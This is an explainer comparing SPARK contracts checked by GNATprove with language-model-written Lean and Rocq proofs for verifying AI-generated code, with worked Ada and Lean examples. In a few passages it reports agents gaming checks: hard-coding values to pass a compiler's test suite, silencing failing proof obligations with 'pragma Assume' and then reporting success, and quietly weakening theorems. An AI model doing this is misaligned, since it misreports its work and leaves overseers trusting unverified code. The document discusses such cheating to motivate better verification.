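# Verifying AI-written code with SPARK contracts and automated provers, compared with proofs written by language models

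## What does it mean to prove a program correct, and who checks the proof?

Formal verification means proving, with an argument that a machine can check, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Most programmers check software by testing it and reading one another's changes, and verification replaces part of that testing and review with mathematical proof. For decades it took so much work that people used it mostly in research projects and a few critical systems, such as aircraft software and cryptography. That began to change around 2025, when language models that already wrote code became good at writing the material that proofs need.

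Engineers can try to prove AI-written code correct in two ways. One is to use SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language in which a programmer states, in a few lines, what each piece of code requires and guarantees. A tool called GNATprove then tries to prove automatically that the code complies. The other is to have a language model write a long proof for a system such as Rocq or Lean, which checks it step by step. The evidence on both methods involves commercial interests. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and Anthropic sells Claude, a model that has written SPARK annotations as well as Rocq and Lean proofs.

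### Testing and proof

Take a function that strips the minus sign from a whole number:

```ada
function Magnitude (X : Integer) return Integer is
  (if X < 0 then -X else X);
```

With the usual compilers, an Ada `Integer` occupies 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The function works for every input except the lowest. Negating −2,147,483,648 gives a number one larger than the type can hold, and the program fails with an overflow error. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting this one bad input among 4,294,967,296. An experienced tester would try the extremes first, and a computer could run all four billion cases. But a function with two such inputs would take about 585 years to test in full at a billion tests a second, and most useful functions take far more than two numbers.

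A proof goes by cases. If X is zero or more, the function returns it unchanged, and it fits. If X is negative, the result is −X, which fits as long as X is not the lowest value. Two cases dispose of four billion inputs, and the attempt to write the second one down exposes the missing condition. In SPARK the programmer can add it:

```ada
function Magnitude (X : Integer) return Integer is
  (if X < 0 then -X else X)
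with
  Pre  => X > Integer'First,
  Post => Magnitude'Result >= 0
          and (Magnitude'Result = X or Magnitude'Result = -X);
```

The lines after `with` are a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or never do. A specification attached to a single subprogram (a function or procedure) is a contract. Its precondition, marked `Pre`, states what must hold when the subprogram is called, and its postcondition, marked `Post`, states what the subprogram guarantees when it returns. Because of the precondition here, any code that calls `Magnitude` must be proved never to pass it the lowest integer.

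To check the function, GNATprove generates proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must be true for the code to be safe and for the contract to hold. The obligation for overflow is that, for every X, if $-2^{31} < X < 0$, then $-X \le 2^{31}-1$. GNATprove generates it because the code negates X, even if there is no postcondition. Proving all the obligations of this kind establishes absence of run-time errors, meaning that no overflow, out-of-bounds access, division by zero or similar fault can occur. The postcondition adds further obligations, and proving those establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what its specification says.

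A proof covers every input, but only for the properties that someone wrote in the specification. If the postcondition had required only a result of zero or more, a function that always returned 0 would have passed.

### Code that outruns its reviewers

Programmers usually rely on review by another person to catch what tests miss, and AI has made that review harder to keep up with. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company with widespread access to AI. It found that AI-assisted authors burdened reviewers with the number and size of their changes, and sometimes took too little responsibility for them. Using AI to review code was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This is a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to use such tools,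 but it offers no evidence that AI review alone will close the gap. Some employers deliberately add to the load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of merged changes per engineer.

Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the first finding, though less obviously in the second.

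More tests help less when the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, as often happens, because both can share one wrong assumption and the tests will still pass. Philipp (2026) acknowledges this risk for his own collection of agent-written security software in *The Prover Is the Judge*. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, gives a cruder example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Anthropic's AI agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and by his account it contains hard-coded values that satisfy the test suite and will not generalise. He concedes that randomised testing of general properties would probably expose this trick, but argues that a system under enough pressure to pass can overfit to any fixed set of tests, while a proof leaves no untested inputs to exploit. AdaCore makes a similar case for its own product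 in *How to Prove the Correctness of AI-Generated Code Using Formal Methods* (2026), calling traditional testing insufficient for code that non-deterministic models produce from ambiguous prompts.

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it, a conclusion many verification researchers share. He considers proofs an unusually good job for language models because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The hard part is then deciding what to prove.

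### Two divisions of labour

Somebody has to find a proof, and something has to confirm it. SPARK and the proof assistants split these jobs differently.

In SPARK, a person or a model writes annotations, which are contracts and other logical statements added to the code for the prover, and a solver finds the proof. The approach descends from work by Tony Hoare in 1969, as Cramer and McIntyre note in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025). GNATprove passes each obligation to one or more SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, programs that decide automatically whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied. The solver searches for values that would violate the obligation. For the overflow obligation, it searches for an X between $-2^{31}$ and 0 whose negation is too large. If no such X can exist, the obligation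 holds. Without the precondition, $-2^{31}$ itself is such an X, and the tool can show it to the programmer as a counterexample. A solver may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

When a prover can't complete a proof on its own, the programmer has to help. A loop usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass and lets the prover reason about all passes at once. Harder arguments need intermediate assertions or ghost code. Ghost code is written only for specifications and proofs, and the compiler removes it from the finished program. Practitioners call this method auto-active because it combines automatic search with human hints. The hints have to be well chosen, since solvers struggle when given too many facts. *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (2026), a conference talk, describes controlling the number of facts as the key to verifying larger programs.

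A program with a short contract can therefore still need many lines of code and assertions. The blog post *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* describes an experiment in which Claude wrote and proved a fast exponentiation routine in SPARK. The one-line postcondition stated that the result equals `Base ** Exp`. The first version of the body ran to more than 130 lines, which the blogger thought absurd for an algorithm that fits on a business card. After a fresh start, Claude needed about 50 lines, many of them assertions for the prover. The work took about an hour, most of it spent waiting for GNATprove. The blogger liked that a reviewer could study the interface, about a quarter of the code, and only glance through the rest for cheating.

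Dafny and Verus divide the work in the same way as SPARK. Dafny, which Rustan Leino designed at Microsoft Research, is a separate language with built-in contracts and loop invariants. It compiles to Java, C#, Go and Python, among others, and sends its proof obligations to the solver Z3. Verus does a similar job for Rust, with specifications written in the Rust source.

With a proof assistant, a person or a model writes the proof. To prove the same fact about `Magnitude` in Lean, the author would state it as a theorem, split the proof into the negative and non-negative cases, and prove each one. Small programs called tactics can automate much of this, but the kernel, the small core of the system, still checks every proof and accepts or rejects it. Rocq (formerly Coq, begun in 1984), Isabelle (1986) and the more recent Lean all work this way.

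Such proofs used to take experts a very long time. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and its Isabelle proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof per line of code by Kleppmann's calculation. Language models can reduce that time. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

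The two methods also differ in their trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to be valid but that the proof itself does not establish. Both rely on the specification. With a proof assistant, the only proof-checking code that must be trusted is the kernel, which De Moura puts at a few thousand lines, small enough for one person to audit. Programmers have also independently rewritten Lean's kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone, according to the Lean project (2026). SPARK users normally take the solver's answer as final, so they rely on the solver and the software that translates the program into formulas, which are much larger than a kernel.

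The methods overlap in places. When an obligation is hard to prove automatically, GNATprove can pass it to a proof assistant. De Moura, who created Lean, also created Z3, one of the solvers that SPARK uses.

### SPARK since 1987

Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings produced the first version of SPARK in 1987 at the University of Southampton, with sponsorship from the UK Ministry of Defence. It was one of several attempts at the time to add logical annotations to Ada; Moy's *Preuve auto-active de programmes en SPARK* also lists ANNA, from the same year, and Penelope, from 1990. In the early 1990s the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for all of the aircraft's Risk Class 1 systems. According to *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (2024), by Chapman, Dross and other members of the SPARK team, automatic provers were still weak, so the programme at first used only the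 restricted language and an analysis of how information flows through the code. Annotations in those years were special comments that an ordinary Ada compiler ignored. Ada 2012 then made contracts part of the language, and the team redesigned SPARK from scratch, rebuilt the analyser around SMT solvers, and released the result as SPARK 2014. Contracts also became executable, so a programmer can compile them into a program and test them like any other code. SPARK added support for pointers in 2019, with an ownership rule like Rust's, and NVIDIA now uses SPARK for security-critical firmware.

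### Cheaper, and more trustworthy?

The case for SPARK over model-written proofs rests on two independent claims, that contracts take less work and that they deserve more trust.

Ochem (2026), AdaCore's chief product officer, makes the most direct statement on cost in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. He had an agent repair a SPARK proof he had written seven years earlier, which no longer went through with the latest prover. The agent finished in about an hour and spent most of that time running the prover, which Ochem calls "arguably much cheaper" than running a large model. This is plausible, because a solver's search uses ordinary computing power, whereas a model would have to write the argument out. But Ochem gives no cost figures for either, and his agent started from code that already contained most of the reasoning. His proof also broke while the code stayed the same, which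 supports De Moura's objection that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes. The repair was quick, but a cost comparison should include it.

Philipp reports a larger saving, with agents producing verified SPARK code for roughly 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. He compared the agents with a junior developer who needed about six weeks for one cryptographic scheme. This comparison shows how much effort agents save within SPARK, but not how much effort a Lean proof of the same scheme would have taken.

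Trusting a proof means trusting both the checker and the specification. Proof assistants start with an advantage on the checker because of their kernels, and the verification company Galois, in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, ranks tools such as Lean as the most trustworthy in formal methods. The argument for contracts is that mistakes in the specification may be easier to notice, because a contract uses the programming language that the engineer already reads, sits next to the code it governs, and can run as a test. Whether engineers do notice more mistakes that way is an empirical question. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* gives Lean the same credit as SPARK, because a reviewer using Lean can read the theorem and skip the proof.

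Agents can cheat with both SPARK and proof assistants. One of Philipp's agents suppressed failing proof obligations with `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. Models that write for proof assistants sometimes weaken a theorem until it is easy to prove, without saying so. In both cases the tool reports that everything has passed, and only someone who reads the assumptions or the theorem statement will notice the cheating.

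## How does GNATprove turn a short contract into a proof?

GNATprove first checks that the code stays within the SPARK subset and traces how data flows through it. It then translates the code into a simpler language, computes the proof obligations, and passes them to SMT solvers. The example in this section is a binary search, which is small enough to follow through every stage and contains a mistake that both programmers and language models make.

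### A contract for binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted table by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. In its February 2026 demonstration, AdaCore used GitHub Copilot to implement a binary search from a SPARK contract, and the proof exposed a couple of problematic corner cases. Such a contract can look like this:

```ada
type Extended_Index is new Natural;
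subtype Index is Extended_Index range 1 .. Extended_Index'Last - 1;
type Table is array (Index range <>) of Integer;

function Sorted (T : Table) return Boolean is
  (for all I in T'Range =>
     (for all J in T'Range => (if I < J then T (I) <= T (J))))
with Ghost;

function Search (T : Table; Key : Integer) return Extended_Index with
  Pre  => Sorted (T),
  Post => (if Search'Result = 0
           then (for all I in T'Range => T (I) /= Key)
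           else Search'Result in T'Range
                and then T (Search'Result) = Key);
```

`Extended_Index` runs from 0 to 2,147,483,647. `Index`, the type that numbers table entries, excludes both endpoints. A table can start at any index, and `T'Range` is the range of its indices. The precondition requires a sorted table. Under the postcondition, a result of 0 means no entry equals `Key`, and any other result is the index of an entry equal to `Key`.

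The types follow Marché's *Binary Search, SPARK/Ada version*. His postcondition lets the function return any number outside the table's index range when the value is missing, while this one requires it to return 0.

Suppose that a coding agent receives this contract and returns the following body:

```ada
function Search (T : Table; Key : Integer) return Extended_Index is
   Low, High, Mid : Extended_Index;
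begin
   if T'Length = 0 then
      return 0;
   end if;
   Low  := T'First;
   High := T'Last;
   while Low <= High loop
      Mid := (Low + High) / 2;
      if T (Mid) < Key then
         Low := Mid + 1;
      elsif T (Mid) > Key then
         High := Mid - 1;
      else
         return Mid;
      end if;
   end loop;
   return 0;
end Search;
```

The code reads well and would pass most test suites. The line that computes `Mid` is wrong.

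### Restrictions and data flow

Before trying to prove anything, GNATprove checks that the code obeys SPARK's restrictions. The most important ones concern aliasing and side effects.

Aliasing means that two names refer to the same piece of memory. If a procedure sets X to 0 and Y to 1, and a caller could pass one variable as both, a postcondition stating that X is 0 and Y is 1 could not hold. SPARK forbids such calls, so a prover can assume that changing one variable does not change any other. Unrestricted pointers would bring the problem back, because any two might point to the same memory. SPARK therefore applies an ownership policy, described in AdaCore's *Language Restrictions*. At any moment, either one pointer may read and write a piece of memory, or several pointers may only read it. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, full support for pointers would make this kind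 of verification infeasible, because of the limits of current technology or the effort it would demand from users. SPARK restricts concurrent tasks for the same reason.

A function has a side effect if it changes something as well as returning a value. If `Sorted` rearranged the table while inspecting it, evaluating the precondition would alter the program's behaviour. The ban on side effects also lets GNATprove turn an ordinary Ada function into a mathematical one and use it in formulas (Kosmatov, Marché and colleagues, *Static versus Dynamic Verification in Why3, Frama-C and SPARK 2014*, 2016). SPARK now accepts functions with side effects if the programmer marks them as such, but they can appear only on the right-hand side of an assignment.

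Some code, such as code that uses a network socket, can't follow these rules. The programmer can exclude the body of a subprogram that contains such code from analysis and keep the subprogram's contract. GNATprove then relies on the contract without checking the body.

GNATprove then runs flow analysis, which works out what each subprogram reads and writes. It checks that no code reads a variable before giving it a value, and that the code respects any data dependencies the programmer has declared. `Search` declares `Low`, `High` and `Mid` without initial values, and flow analysis confirms, without a solver, that every path assigns them before using them. By default, a subprogram's inputs must be fully initialised when the call begins, and its outputs when it returns. This rule saves programmers from writing contracts about initialisation, but *The Work of Proof in SPARK* (Dross, 2022) shows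 that it rejects a correct program that fills in a record one field at a time in separate procedures, unless the programmer adds annotations. The proof stage assumes that all variables hold valid values, so its results are sound only once the programmer has dealt with the messages from flow analysis.

### Translation to Why3

GNATprove first translates the program into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform, because Ada is a large language and generating formulas from it directly would take a huge amount of work. Researchers at Inria in France developed Why3, and tools for C and Java also use it.

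WhyML integers are unbounded, so the translation has to state Ada's limits explicitly. *The GNATprove tool for SPARK and other similar tools* (Jackson, 2023) gives a small example. An Ada function takes two `Natural` numbers, A and B, and returns A + 1 if A < B, and B − 1 otherwise. In WhyML, A and B become integers, each with a condition that it lies between 0 and 2,147,483,647, and the result must lie in the same range. Simple arithmetic then reveals the bug. A + 1 can't be too large, because A is smaller than B, but if A and B are both 0, the result is −1, which is below the range.

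Ada's types therefore supply facts that a programmer would otherwise have to write as annotations. In the binary search, they establish that every index of a table entry lies between 1 and 2,147,483,646. The translation also labels each check with its place in the source code, so GNATprove can report an unproved formula as a message about a particular line and column.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

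Why3 generates proof obligations by computing weakest preconditions, a method that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975. The weakest precondition of a statement $S$ for a condition $Q$, written $WP(S, Q)$, is the least demanding condition that must hold before $S$ runs for $Q$ to hold afterwards. Filliâtre (2026), in *The Why and How of Deductive Program Verification*, gives the rules, which for the basic statements are:

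$$
\begin{aligned}
WP(x := t,\; Q) &= Q[x \mapsto t] \\
WP(S_1;\, S_2,\; Q) &= WP(S_1,\; WP(S_2,\, Q)) \\
WP(\text{if } c \text{ then } S_1 \text{ else } S_2,\; Q) &= (c \to WP(S_1, Q)) \wedge (\neg c \to WP(S_2, Q))
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $Q[x \mapsto t]$ is $Q$ with $x$ replaced by $t$. For example, if x must be greater than 10 after `x := x + 1`, then x + 1 must be greater than 10 before it. For a sequence of statements, the calculation starts at the last one and moves up. When it reaches the top of a subprogram, the remaining task is to prove that the precondition implies the resulting formula. The calculation is mechanical and requires no guessing unless the program contains a loop.

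The rule for `if` copies $Q$ into both branches, so applying it naively to 20 consecutive `if` statements could produce about a million copies. Why3's *The VC Generators* describes a calculation that avoids this growth.

An operation that can fail adds a condition of its own. An array access requires an index within bounds, a division requires a non-zero divisor, and a 32-bit addition requires a sum that fits. For the agent's line this gives:

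$$WP\big(Mid := (Low + High)/2,\; Q\big) = \big(Low + High \le 2^{31}-1\big) \wedge Q\big[Mid \mapsto (Low + High)/2\big]$$

The lower limit needs no attention, because neither `Low` nor `High` can be negative. At this point in the program, the loop condition guarantees that `Low` is at most `High`. Even if we also grant that both are indices of entries in the table, the overflow obligation is:

$$\forall\, Low, High.\quad 1 \le Low \le High \le 2^{31}-2 \;\to\; Low + High \le 2^{31}-1$$

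This is false. If `Low` is 1,500,000,000 and `High` is 2,000,000,000, both are legal indices, but their sum is 3,500,000,000, and the largest value the type can hold is 2,147,483,647. A table indexed from 1,500,000,000 to 2,000,000,000 produces these values on the first pass through the loop. It would hold about 500 million integers and take up two gigabytes. A table with a single entry at index 1,500,000,000, which few testers would think to try, also causes an overflow, because `Low` and `High` are then both 1,500,000,000 and their sum is too large.

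In *Proving the correctness of a binary search procedure with SPARK/Ada*, Bernardini made the same mistake while learning SPARK. GNATprove warned that the overflow check might fail and gave a counterexample in which the two variables were two and four below the largest value of the index type. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use a table that large, but fixed the line anyway.

The repair is to add half the distance between the two ends to the lower one:

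```ada
Mid := Low + (High - Low) / 2;
```

`High - Low` can't overflow, since `Low` is at least 1 and at most `High`. Half of that difference, rounded down, is between 0 and `High - Low`, so `Mid` is between `Low` and `High`. With the values above, `Mid` is 1,750,000,000.

### The loop invariant

With the overflow fixed, GNATprove still can't prove that `T (Mid)` stays inside the table. AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* runs the tool on a similar binary search that already uses the safe formula, and GNATprove warns that the array index might be out of bounds and the postcondition might fail. Both warnings arise because a prover can't follow a loop pass by pass when the number of passes has no fixed limit. GNATprove instead considers one arbitrary pass, and it assumes only the types of the variables that the loop changes and the loop invariant. Without an invariant, `Low` could be 0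 and `High` could lie far beyond the end of the table.

The rule for a loop with invariant $J$ is:

$$WP(\text{while } c \text{ do } S,\; Q) = J \;\wedge\; \forall \vec{x}.\,\big[(J \wedge c \to WP(S, J)) \wedge (J \wedge \neg c \to Q)\big]$$

where $\vec{x}$ stands for the variables that the loop changes. The invariant must hold at the start, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply what the rest of the program needs once the loop ends. This is proof by induction, with the invariant as the induction hypothesis. For `Search`, the following annotations go at the top of the loop body:

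```ada
pragma Loop_Variant (Decreases => High - Low);
pragma Loop_Invariant (T'First <= Low and High <= T'Last);
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all I in T'Range => (if I < Low then T (I) < Key));
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all I in T'Range => (if I > High then T (I) > Key));
```

In words, `Low` and `High` stay within the table, every entry to the left of `Low` is less than `Key`, and every entry to the right of `High` is greater than `Key`. So if `Key` is in the table, it must be at a position from `Low` to `High`.

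The invariant lets GNATprove prove that the run-time checks pass. During a pass, `T'First` ≤ `Low` ≤ `Mid` ≤ `High` ≤ `T'Last`, so `T (Mid)` is a real entry and `Mid` lies between 1 and 2,147,483,646. `Mid + 1` is then at most 2,147,483,647 and `Mid - 1` is at least 0, so both just fit in `Extended_Index`. This is why `Index` leaves out the two ends of `Extended_Index`. If the agent had declared `High` as an `Index`, searching a table that starts at 1 for a value smaller than every entry would have set `High` to 0 and raised an error.

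At entry, `Low` is `T'First` and `High` is `T'Last`. No element of `T` comes before `Low` or after `High`, so the statements about elements in those positions hold trivially.

Each pass takes one of three branches. If `T (Mid) < Key`, the new `Low` is `Mid + 1`, and the invariant requires every entry up to and including `Mid` to be smaller than `Key`. The table is sorted, so each of those entries is at most `T (Mid)`, which is smaller than `Key`. If `T (Mid) > Key`, a symmetric argument applies to `High`. Otherwise `T (Mid)` equals `Key`, and the function returns `Mid`, a non-zero index of an entry equal to `Key`, as the postcondition requires.

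When the loop exits, `Low` is greater than `High`, so every index is either less than `Low` or greater than `High`. Every entry is therefore either smaller or larger than `Key`, so none equals it. The function returns 0, as the postcondition requires for a missing value. If the table is empty, the function never reaches the loop, and returning 0 is correct because there are no entries.

The sortedness precondition is used only to preserve the invariant, but without it the proof fails.

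The first pragma, the loop variant, is used to prove that the loop terminates. The rules so far establish only partial correctness, which means the result is right if the program finishes. Filliâtre points out that an endless loop therefore satisfies any postcondition, even `False`, so an agent could meet every contract with code that never returns. A loop variant is a quantity that must move in one direction on each pass and cannot do so forever. Here each pass either raises `Low` or lowers `High`, so `High - Low` shrinks until the loop ends. GNATprove checks that SPARK functions terminate even if the contract doesn't mention termination.

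Marché lists 24 obligations for his version of the program, including eight for his four invariants and one for the postcondition. An older solver, CVC4, proved all of them in 0.77 seconds.

### One subprogram at a time

GNATprove treats a call much like a loop. It doesn't look inside the called subprogram, and uses only the contract:

$$WP(r := f(t),\; Q) = Pre_f(t) \wedge \forall r.\,\big(Post_f(t, r) \to Q\big)$$

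At each call to `Search`, GNATprove has to prove the precondition that the table is sorted, perhaps from the postcondition of a sorting procedure. After the call, it can rely on the postcondition that the result is either 0 or the index of a matching entry. When GNATprove checks the body of `Search`, it assumes the precondition and has to prove the postcondition.

A vague contract can therefore make a correct caller unprovable. In Dross's example, a procedure `Increment` adds 1 to X. Its precondition excludes the largest integer, and its postcondition guarantees only that X has grown. Another procedure sets X to 0 and calls `Increment` twice. The program is correct, but GNATprove can't prove the second call safe. After the first call, the postcondition guarantees only that X is greater than 0, so X could be the largest integer. When the postcondition specifies that X has grown by exactly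 1, GNATprove proves both procedures.

This modular approach lets the method scale to large programs. If six subprograms each call the next and each has ten possible paths, a tool that followed every call into the body might face a million combinations of paths. Checking the subprograms separately involves only 60 paths. If an agent rewrites the body of `Search` without changing its contract, the proofs of all its callers remain valid. AdaCore's *Proof of Functional Correctness* notes that programmers can also start proving a caller earlier than they could test it.

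The drawback is that someone has to write contracts, even for internal subprograms. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* describes two ways GNATprove reduces this work. GNATprove can analyse a simple local subprogram that has no contract as if its code were written at the call. And when a function's body is a single expression, GNATprove uses that expression as the postcondition. `Sorted` is such a function. If it were an ordinary function with a loop and no postcondition, the precondition of `Search` would give the prover no information about the order of the entries.

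### Solvers and time limits

Why3 first produces one large formula for each subprogram. It then splits that formula into smaller ones, each about a specific property, such as an array index being in bounds or an invariant being preserved (Dailler, Marché and Moy, 2018, *Lightweight Interactive Proving inside an Automatic Program Verifier*). The smaller formulas go to the SMT solvers. According to AdaCore's *Alternative Provers*, GNATprove uses only cvc5 by default but can also call Z3 and Alt-Ergo. It tries the chosen solvers in turn until one finds a proof.

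Using several solvers helps because they have different strengths, and GNATprove deliberately widens those differences. Dross gives the example of Ada's modular integers, which wrap around instead of overflowing. GNATprove presents them to cvc5 and Z3 as strings of bits, which suits operations on individual bits, and to Alt-Ergo as mathematical integers, which suits ordinary arithmetic.

Users choose how hard the solvers should try by setting a proof level from 0 to 4. AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* gives the settings:

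| Proof level | Solvers | Time limit per solver | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cvc5 | 1 second | off |
| 1 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 1 second | off |
| 2 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 5 seconds | on |
| 3 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 20 seconds | on |
| 4 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 60 seconds | on |

At level 4, a formula that none of the three solvers can prove can take three minutes, while an easy one takes a fraction of a second. Philipp ran GNATprove on his agents' code mostly at level 2, with level 4 where needed, and a full run over the collection took hours.

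With a time limit, the outcome depends on the machine, since a proof that takes four seconds on a fast laptop may miss a five-second limit on a busy server. For repeatable results, users can limit the number of reasoning steps instead. The default is only 100 steps if the user sets neither a level nor a limit. The third-party tool adacovex, which runs GNATprove and grades the results, raises it to 10,000 because the default can leave provable checks unproved, according to its *Proving and writing SPARK proofs*. GNATprove also records which solver proved each check and how many steps it took, so a later run can replay the proof without repeating the search.

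### When a check stays unproved

A proof can fail even when the program is correct. The logic behind these formulas is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every one of them correctly. A tool therefore has to miss some bugs or leave some correct code unproved. GNATprove does the latter and, barring bugs in the tool itself, proves only true formulas.

AdaCore's binary search shows that the solvers can fail to verify a correct program even when its invariant is true. In one attempt, the invariant specified only that the entry just before `Left` is too small and the entry just after `Right` is too large. Because the table is sorted, this implies that all entries further out are also too small or too large. The solvers proved the invariant, but with 60 seconds per check they could not use it to prove that the value was missing. The proof succeeded when the invariant covered every entry before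 `Left` and after `Right`.

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible causes of an unproved check. The code or the assertion may be wrong. An annotation may be missing, such as a stronger postcondition on a called subprogram. GNATprove may not model some language feature precisely enough. The solver may need more time, or it may be unable to find the proof at all, as often happens with certain kinds of arithmetic. The wording of the message helps to distinguish the last two causes. If the provers "reached" a limit, a higher proof level may work. If they "gave up", more time won't help, and the user should try another solver or add an intermediate assertion.

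Counterexamples help most when they reveal an assumption that the programmer never wrote down. One of AdaCore's teaching examples has a procedure that raises X towards a ceiling C, which starts at 100. The code adds 10 whenever X is below 90, but GNATprove can't prove that X stays within the ceiling. In the counterexample, C is 0 and X goes from 0 to 10. The programmer had assumed that C would always be 100, but had declared it as a variable. Declaring it as a constant makes the proof succeed. But Dailler and colleagues warn that counterexamples may be spurious or missing, particularly in complex cases, because the solver often runs out of time before it has checked that its values make sense. One addition is enough to confirm the overflow counterexample for `Search`.

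An unproved check also affects the results that follow it. *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty, 2017) gives the example of two consecutive lines that both divide by Z. GNATprove reports that the first division might fail and that the second is proved. The second result is logically correct, but it depends on the first check passing, because if Z were 0 the first line would raise an exception and the second would never run. Similarly, a caller's proof relies on the postcondition of the subprogram it calls, so it means little until GNATprove has proved that subprogram too. Even if GNATprove proves 99% of the checks, the corresponding 99% of the code isn't necessarily safe.

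### Assurance levels and ghost code

Proof levels control how long the solvers run. A separate scale of five levels, named after materials, describes how much a team has proved. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Assurance level | What the team has established | In the binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code obeys SPARK's restrictions | `Sorted` and `Search` have no side effects |
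| Bronze | Data flow is correct and no code reads uninitialised variables | Every path assigns `Low`, `High` and `Mid` before reading them |
| Silver | Absence of run-time errors | `Mid` never overflows or falls outside the table |
| Gold | Selected important properties hold | For example, any non-zero result is an index of the table |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness | The complete postcondition holds |

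Reaching Silver already requires some annotations. `Search` needs the part of its invariant that keeps `Low` and `High` inside the table, but not a sorted table or a postcondition. Reaching Silver doesn't prove that the answer is right.

GNATprove has one mode for Stone, one for Bronze, and one with two names, Silver and Gold. It has no Platinum mode. The tool attempts every obligation it generates, so whether the result counts as Silver, Gold or Platinum depends on what the contracts specify. A person has to judge whether they cover everything that matters. Adacovex automatically awards Platinum when GNATprove has proved every obligation and nobody has waived any by hand. That rule is strict about proofs, but a program with trivial contracts could satisfy it.

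The higher levels often need ghost code. `Sorted` is marked `Ghost`, so the compiler reports an error if ordinary code calls it. Ghost code can be much more elaborate. For an elliptic-curve routine called X25519, Philipp's agents proved that the fast implementation matched a ghost model of the underlying arithmetic. The model would be of no use in the running program, but it clearly defines the correct answer.

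### Running the contracts

SPARK contracts can also run as checks inside the program. A program compiled with the switch `-gnata` evaluates each precondition when a call begins and each postcondition when it ends, and raises an exception if one is false. Kosmatov and colleagues say a major goal of the 2014 redesign was for a contract to mean the same thing when it runs as when GNATprove proves it.

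A contract can therefore contain a run-time error itself. Bernardini's precondition compared the search value with the first entry of the table, and GNATprove reported that the first entry might not exist. This baffled him until he saw the counterexample, a table whose first index was 1 and whose last was 0, which is how Ada represents an empty table. He had to require a non-empty table before referring to its first entry.

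Checking contracts at run time is useful even if a team plans to prove everything. A few tests with the checks switched on can expose a wrong postcondition in seconds, before anyone spends an hour looking for an invariant to support it. The checks also help when unproved code calls proved code. GNATprove verifies a precondition at every call it analyses, but if code outside SPARK calls `Search` with an unsorted table, only a run-time check will catch the error.

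When GNATprove has proved a whole program free of run-time errors, the team can gain some speed by removing the overflow and array-bounds checks that the compiler normally inserts. Contracts can take far longer to run than those checks. `Sorted`, as written above, compares every pair of indices. For a table with a million entries, checking this precondition takes a trillion steps, while the search itself looks at about 20 entries.

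## How does a language model write a proof for a proof assistant?

To prove a theorem in Rocq or Lean, a language model writes a few lines of the proof, runs the proof assistant, reads any errors, and repeats these steps until the kernel accepts the whole proof.

### Goals, tactics and lemmas

Suppose a Lean program has two functions that add up a list of natural numbers:

```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
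  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

def totalFrom (acc : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => acc
  | x :: xs => totalFrom (acc + x) xs
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, and `x :: xs` is a list that begins with `x` and continues with `xs`. The first function adds the first number to the total of the rest. The second works like a loop and keeps a running sum, `acc`. It turns `totalFrom 0 [3, 4]` into `totalFrom 3 [4]`, then into `totalFrom 7 []`, and returns 7. `total` is easier to understand and `totalFrom` needs less memory on a long list, so a programmer might treat `total` as the specification and prove that `totalFrom` matches it. A first attempt could be:

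```lean
theorem totals_agree (xs : List Nat) : totalFrom 0 xs = total xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => rfl
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [totalFrom, total]
    rw [ih]
```

The first line states the theorem, and everything after `by` is the proof. It consists of tactics, each of which transforms the goal, the statement that remains to be proved. The tactic `induction` replaces the goal with two new ones. One is the theorem for the empty list, and `rfl` proves it by computing both sides. The other is the theorem for `x :: xs`, where the proof may assume, under the name `ih`, that the theorem already holds for `xs`. Next, `simp only` applies the two definitions, which leaves:

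```
ih : totalFrom 0 xs = total xs
⊢ totalFrom (0 + x) xs = x + total xs
```

The goal follows the symbol ⊢, and the line above it is the assumption. The last tactic, `rw [ih]`, is meant to replace `totalFrom 0 xs` with `total xs`. It fails because the goal doesn't contain `totalFrom 0 xs`. The running sum in the goal is `0 + x`, and the assumption covers only a running sum of 0.

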